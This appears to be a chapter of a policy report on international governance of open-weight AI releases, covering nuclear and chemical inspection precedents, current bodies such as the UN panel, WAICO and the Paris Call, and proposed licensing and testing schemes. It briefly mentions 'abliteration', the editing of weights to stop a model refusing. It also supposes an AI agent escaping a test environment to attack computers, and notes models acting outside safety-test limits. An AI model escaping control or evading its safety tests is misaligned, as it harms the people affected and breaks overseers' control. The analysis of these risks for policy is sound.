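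*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment facilities in the early 2000s, but Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, says that Iranian whistleblowers revealed the programme and inspectors then confirmed it. The revelation came in 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, which badly weakened the agreement, and it formally ended in October 2025.

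Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to inspect it the next day. That was the day Israel and the United States' bombing of Iran's nuclear sites began. As of November 2026, inspectors still had not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

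IAEA inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites in Iran. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran had not explained what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. It adds that nuclear facilities were also hit in the war that began in February 2026. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied in November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption confuses cause and effect and blames the victim of an attack, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued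 military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but it also left inspectors not knowing where the uranium was. MIRI's draft treaty would allow attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. Such an attack could stop a training run, but a government that expected an attack could send the weights abroad first, and inspectors would be even less likely to find them than the uranium.

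Syria's case moved even more slowly. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

### Violations of the chemical weapons ban

The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, has stronger inspection powers, including challenge inspections at about 12 hours' notice. But it also depends on governments for enforcement. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for violating the chemical weapons ban. Wasil writes that Russia backed Syria and that the Security Council blocked stricter measures.

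In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, and the United States imposed sanctions. But as of November 2024, according to Wasil, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Russia, which has a veto, had much less to fear from the institution than Iraq did.

The Security Council veto matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the United States and China both have one and together hold most of the computing power behind leading AI systems. The IAEA has never had to force either country to open a site, because both choose which facilities to offer it. An AI agency's inspectors would spend most of their time in these two countries. If one of them broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. This can still deter a violation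 if both countries think a race would leave them worse off, but only if each trusts the evidence.

Some of that evidence might come from people rather than equipment. Insiders exposed Iran's nuclear programme before inspectors did, and frontier developers employ thousands of people, many of them openly worried about what they are building. Legal protection for staff who report a secret training run would cost little and would remain as effective when training needed less compute. It would help less in a country that imprisons whistleblowers.

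Speed is the other difficulty. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after its secret nuclear work became public, but the forbidden run in the earlier example would finish in 29 days. Governments would therefore have to agree on penalties in advance to avoid a long debate in the Security Council. The most obvious penalty is to stop selling the violator new chips, which the few countries that control the supply could do within days. That would slow the next training run, but the violator could still finish the current one on the chips it had already installed.

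## Which international arrangements exist now?

As of early December 2026, no international body can inspect an AI developer or stop one from publishing a model's weights. Governments have created bodies that review research, compare test results or hold talks, and some have signed joint promises with companies. In the table, "none reported" means press accounts of the arrangement do not mention that item.

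| Arrangement | Who takes part | Power to inspect | Position on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None; it reviews existing research | Can study them but not rule on them |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | None | Has the development of open models on its agenda |
| Network of national testing institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the EU and the UK | None; members test models that are public or that developers share | No rule |
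| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | None; governments report on themselves | No rule |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states, including China | None | Encourages open-source development |
| US–China channel and dialogue | The two governments | None reported | None reported |
| Paris Call | Nine states and about ten companies | None; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Recognises both their benefits and the risk that users remove safeguards |
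| White House Accord | The US government and American companies | Outside auditors, hired by the companies | None reported |

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it summarises existing research. Its yearly report covers civilian AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot demand documents from a company or test a model that its developer keeps private.

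The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next session is due in New York in 2027. The scientific panel released its preliminary report there in Geneva. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report called urgently for guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced four measures, none of which is a system for testing or inspecting models: a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for sharing skills and an initiative on environmental transparency.

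The UN leans towards releasing open-weight models. Member states counted open AI models among "digital public goods" in the Global Digital Compact they adopted in 2024, and the General Assembly put the development of such models on the Dialogue's agenda. Diplomats agreed on this language before open-weight models could build working cyber exploits.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks. He warned that people need international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The deadline falls during his successor's term.

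A year is very little time to set up an international framework for AI. The IAEA came into being about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, and talks on autonomous weapons have gone far more slowly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a group of government experts that has discussed these weapons since 2017. At the end of 2025, states still disagreed about how to define the weapons, and even about whether to include the word "lethal". The group works by consensus, so a few governments can hold it up. An AI framework would face the same problem if countries negotiated it by consensus.

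Nobody at the UN is negotiating a treaty on AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation.

### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of government bodies that test AI models, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Each body answers to its own government, which pays for it. The British one grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. The network has no inspectors and cannot give orders to developers.

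Its members can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission once the weights are public. Their first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and in 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, although China is not a founding member. But after the weights are public, a bad result can no longer prevent the release. To test a model earlier, they need the developer's cooperation or a national law that requires it.

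### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country supervises its own developers and reports to a conference of the parties. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified.

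Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about dangerous releases. It has no rule on publishing weights, it largely exempts research and national security, and each country may choose how to apply it to private companies. Still, it is the only arrangement in the table that would impose binding duties on countries in how they treat AI.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

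China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by November. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, published an earlier list of 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States or any EU country.

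The organisation is still being set up. Its agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the first ratification on 6 November.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. As Magliveras explains, it will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage an open-source ecosystem. The listed functions do not include inspecting developers or approving releases. Its Council will decide by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must attend, so with 38 members, at least 26 must be present, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision.

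The agreement does not set a budget. Member states will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. These conditions would apply if a large publisher of open-weight models offered to pay for work on standards.

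In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO mostly seems to gather projects that China was already running with individual countries. The economist Alicia García Herrero believes China wants to make open-weight models the world's default. She notes that the day after the signing, Xi urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. If she is right, a limit on releases would take away much of what China offers the other members. Blablová thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models as their use spreads.

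### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026, and on the 25th the White House said they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, and that the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

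These details come from the American side. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The same article reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

One government can use such a channel to warn the other that something has gone wrong. A warning could help if an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and began attacking computers in the other country, but it would help less if a dangerous open-weight model were already public. The two governments could also use the dialogue to discuss releases before they happen, if both wanted to. Scher and colleagues' plan would begin with confidence-building measures of this kind.

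### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security at a meeting organised by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A list published the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

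Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The tenth company on the Canadian list, Sakana AI, is not on the Dutch one.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon are not on either list of signatories. Most of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have therefore not signed, although Mistral and OpenAI have.

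In the text, developers acknowledge the main weakness of open weights, which is the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. This includes "abliteration", or editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Developers also recognise the importance of addressing this risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but the text includes no measure that would do both. They promise to be able to shut down models, but only in operations "within their control", so the promise does not cover copies that other people run.

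Most of the other commitments are just as loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agree to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. The version published by the Élysée, the French presidency, lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Call as weak. The criticism is fair, since the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

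Governments also promised confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks. This may turn out to be the Call's most useful commitment for detecting violations.

An earlier promise, which the Call mentions, was stronger in one respect. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.AI), committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a set threshold. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the promise covers open-weight models. But each company sets its own threshold, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks the promise.

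The UK wants to raise international AI rules at the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments whose absence from such talks matters most.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is national and voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

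These dates make the Accord more concrete than the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI have joined both, while Google and Meta have joined only the Accord. The Accord includes no Chinese developers. An auditor with enough access could find a dangerous fault before a company published a model's weights. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and no reported term of the Accord lets an auditor or the government stop a release.

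### Why governments have not gone further

Existing bodies do the first of the five jobs that Ho and colleagues described, building scientific agreement, and have begun work on standards and sharing benefits. None has inspectors. OpenAI's May 2026 proposal for a network of national institutes is the closest to what exists, though China would have to join. OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority that could limit deployment in 2023, but no government has offered to give up the powers it would need.

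Governments that welcome a leading role for the UN mostly talk about fairness and access. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. That focus suits countries without a frontier developer, which gain more immediately from cheap models and trained engineers than from inspections in California or Hangzhou. China also insists on respect for national sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

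The Paris signatories want common evaluation methods, but they leave it to national authorities to set or recognise safety standards and to oversee compliance. They say a clear and predictable legal framework is good for safety and business.

In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, while 117 countries voted in favour. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. This is a serious objection to an agency that could decide which models the world may use, but a weak one to a panel that only summarises research.

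The American and Chinese governments disagree sharply about the UN's role but much less about inspection. Neither the arrangements the United States has joined nor the organisation China founded would give foreign inspectors the right to enter American or Chinese developers' data centres.

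## Could an international body govern the release of weights?

An international body could influence a release only before the weights were public, and only with the help of a government that had authority over the developer. That could still be useful for the largest models, but it would do little about stolen weights, small models, or developers in countries that did not join.

Two plans together show how an international body might govern the release of weights. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators license developers under international standards. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) proposes that outside testers examine powerful models and that governments be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

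### One release, step by step

Suppose a company in a member country plans a model that will use 60 billion parameters at a time and train on 40 trillion tokens. The company wants to publish the weights. By the usual estimate, training will take:

6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the training run | National regulator | Plans for training, data and hardware; the data centre's chip records | Licensed data centres may not serve the project |
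| Test the model | Accredited laboratory, chosen by the regulator | Results for the finished model and for versions altered to be dangerous | A developer that denies access gets no permission to release |
| Compare the result with a threshold | The agency sets the threshold and the regulator applies it | Scores, their margin of error, and scores of models already public | The developer changes the model and applies again |
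| Decide on release | National regulator, with appeal to a court | All of the above, and how well defenders have prepared | The developer waits, or offers hosted access only |

Trager and colleagues propose requiring companies to declare training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Their plan would also require licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbid those centres to serve unlicensed projects. Refusing a project a licence would therefore stop the training itself, provided that inspectors could verify how large data centres used their chips.

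Amodei lists four areas for testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do so. Because this company wants to publish the weights, the testing laboratory has to build the most dangerous version of the model that a competent attacker could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would be safest to do this on the developer's own servers, so that the weights are not copied elsewhere.

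The test result may not settle whether a model is below the limit. Suppose the agency sets the limit for published weights at 50% on a test of 100 practical biology questions, and the altered model scores 46%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's true level could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 600 questions, far more than in any of the biology tests Reflection AI used. When the result is unclear, the developer has to wait if it must show that the model is below the limit, but can publish the weights if the regulator must show that the model is above it.

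A delay needs a purpose and an end date, such as six months for DNA suppliers to update their screening, or it becomes a ban. The regulator could also choose vetted access. CFG suggests modelling this on databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive health data only with approved researchers. Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse a release, but they cannot reverse the release of weights that have already been published. He also wants protection against political favouritism, which is one reason to allow appeals to a court.

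The agency does not give the company orders at any of these steps. If a lenient regulator approves a release that breaks the common standard, the agency can act only against the country, and by then the weights are public.

### Where the procedure breaks

While the company waits, a developer outside the agreement may publish an equally capable model. If the agency judged its members' releases by marginal risk, the least careful outsider's releases would then determine what every member could publish.

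Someone could also steal the weights of a model that the regulator had restricted to hosted access. Both plans require developers to guard against theft. The procedure adds some risk, because testers and inspectors learn things that rivals want to know. Trager and colleagues therefore keep international staff away from the leading companies and leave inspection to each company's own government. That protects secrets, but other countries then have to trust what that government reports.

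Fine-tuning can add abilities after a model has passed an evaluation. Trager and colleagues want regulators to require measures against forbidden fine-tuning. A company can enforce such measures on a service it hosts, but not when others run the model on their own computers. The agency could set a lower capability limit for published models to allow for later improvements, though nobody knows how much lower it should be.

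Distillation avoids the procedure altogether. Training a student model of 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about:

6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/2,000 of the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. The agency could cover small models by judging models on ability alone, but it would then have to decide which ones to test. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to CFG.

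### An agreement on biology alone

Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he makes an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks" and because countries have already agreed treaties against such weapons. In his July post for Anthropic, he applied this reasoning to China. Countries that joined an agreement on this risk might promise to test how much their developers' models help with biological weapons, and to forbid publishing the weights of models that exceed a common limit.

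This is the most plausible of the designs, partly because a government would have little reason to cheat. It could keep a dangerous model for its own use and still want to stop its companies from giving the same abilities to terrorists. Compliance would also be easy to check, since any member could download published weights and test them without entering a foreign data centre. But members would detect a violation only after it was irreversible, and they would learn nothing about secret state programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party.

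The agreement would also restrict more than dangerous knowledge of biology. A model that a company wants to publish for programming may be good enough at biology to fail the test. Unless developers find a durable way to remove the dangerous knowledge, the agreement would block the release of the whole model.

Governments would also have to agree on how serious the danger is. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit to beginners, but it could easily have missed a benefit of that size. A government reluctant to restrict its companies could cite the trial in reply to a worried government that cited Anthropic's figures.

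An agreement on biology could also require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening would hinder attackers whichever model they used, including models they had already downloaded. Governments could start with screening even if they could not agree on a limit for models.

### Certifying countries

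Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. For smaller states, the organisation could monitor companies on the government's behalf.

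The plan would require a country to write these trade penalties into its own law before it could be certified. Normally a government has to decide to punish a violator, even though doing so often hurts its own country. Under this plan the penalties would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law.

Trager and colleagues cite the rules against money laundering as evidence that such systems work, since the share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. The figures therefore show that pressure of this kind can change laws, but they don't measure how much crime it prevents.

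Trade penalties work poorly for open weights because customs officers cannot see a download or a foreign model inside a product. If China were uncertified, a strict import rule could also cover a vast range of ordinary goods whose makers use Chinese AI. Few governments would restrict that much trade over one release. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version of their plan could collapse if a few large markets left.

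Chips give members more leverage, but the United States already restricts their sale to China for other reasons. Under the plan, certification would be necessary for buying chips but would not guarantee a sale, so China could accept the standards and still not get the chips.

There would also be little to certify at present. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose models with a numerical trigger. The United States would not qualify for certification of its control of open weights either. In August 2026, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House showed leading companies a voluntary framework for pre-release testing that excluded American open-weight models. Officials might still review such a model later if its abilities increased sharply. Chinese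 open-weight models were also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the news site 观察者网.

### Access in return for restraint

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, starts with the countries that the other plans tend to overlook. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject binding limits if countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

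His model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to each country. A binding agreement on AI would similarly cover only the most extreme risks, including loss of control and biological misuse. Countries would share testing methods and incident reports voluntarily and decide everything else for themselves.

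In return, countries without frontier developers would get help adapting open models to their own languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Apertus, a Swiss model with published weights, data and training methods. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Stauffacher warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers did not deliver enough, so access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

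Open models are both the reward and something a safety agreement might restrict. Stauffacher avoids a conflict for now by setting the binding threshold very high, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP together with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The imagined company's model would fall far below it. Open-weight models also usually trail closed ones by months, so few would be well beyond the state of the art when released, even if they could help someone make a weapon. His threshold would be more useful for controlling new closed models than for deciding which weights a developer may publish. Lowering it would protect people better but take away more of the reward.

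### Why would countries that rely on open models join?

A country that runs its hospitals or ministries on downloaded models has good reasons to refuse international control over the release of weights. The American order against Fable 5 showed how suddenly a foreign government can cut off a hosted service. Stauffacher describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Local copies of a model protect against a foreign cutoff and, if they run on local hardware, against much of the disruption from attacks on data centres abroad.

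But the same country would suffer from a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, and poorer countries often have the weakest health systems. The country might accept a limit on the few most dangerous models if it could keep the models it already had and rely on a replacement for any it gave up. A regional computing centre could run a restricted model for its members, under an agreement that no single government could end. Members would still have less independence than if they could download the model, and each extra copy would give thieves another target.

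These countries also have an alternative in China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not require restraint. An agreement that does would have to offer them more.

Most countries have no company that could publish a frontier model, so two governments could stop the leading releases without the other countries' consent. Those countries would become important if a developer moved to one of them to escape the rules, or if websites in their territory offered weights that other governments had banned.

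### What would Washington and Beijing gain?

Both governments would gain some protection from small groups with dangerous models. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller actors from using open models to threaten them. This shared interest may be the best basis for an agreement, but it also makes other countries suspicious of one.

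A limit on publishing weights would hurt some developers more than others. The largest American developers mostly sell access to closed models, so it would hurt them little and might bring them customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights, so Beijing would be restricting a field in which its own companies lead. China would probably want something in return, and the most obvious concession is advanced chips. Amodei wants China to take part in global testing, but he also wants to deny it those chips, which makes its participation harder to negotiate, though not impossible.

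Neither Trump nor Xi sounded eager for an AI slowdown before their September summit. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In China, calls for a slowdown also looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

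But they were rejecting a general slowdown, which would go much further than limiting the release of a few models. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought there might be room to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. The two governments did agree on a channel for AI incidents, and both have recent reasons to use it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside American models that had acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

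### Shared tests without a power to forbid

Common testing standards are arguably the most an international body will achieve. Governments readily endorse safety in general terms. On 23 July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, issued a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The statement gave nobody the power to delay the release of model weights, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3 four days later.

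Shared tests would still improve on the present situation. CFG points out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little evaluation. If laboratories in Beijing and Washington ran the same test before release, neither government could easily dismiss a bad result as the other's propaganda. Hosting companies could refuse a model that failed, and DNA suppliers and hospitals would know what to prepare for. The laboratories would have to keep some details confidential, because attackers could use a public ranking of how much each model helps with weapons to choose which one to download.

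This modest view of an international body is probably right for the next few years, since no government has offered such a body stronger powers. Governments could still forbid releases themselves. If the United States and China each blocked the release of models that failed the same biological test, the effect on the leading developers would be close to that of a treaty. China could do this by making the licences in its draft export rules depend on the test, while the United States would probably need a new law.
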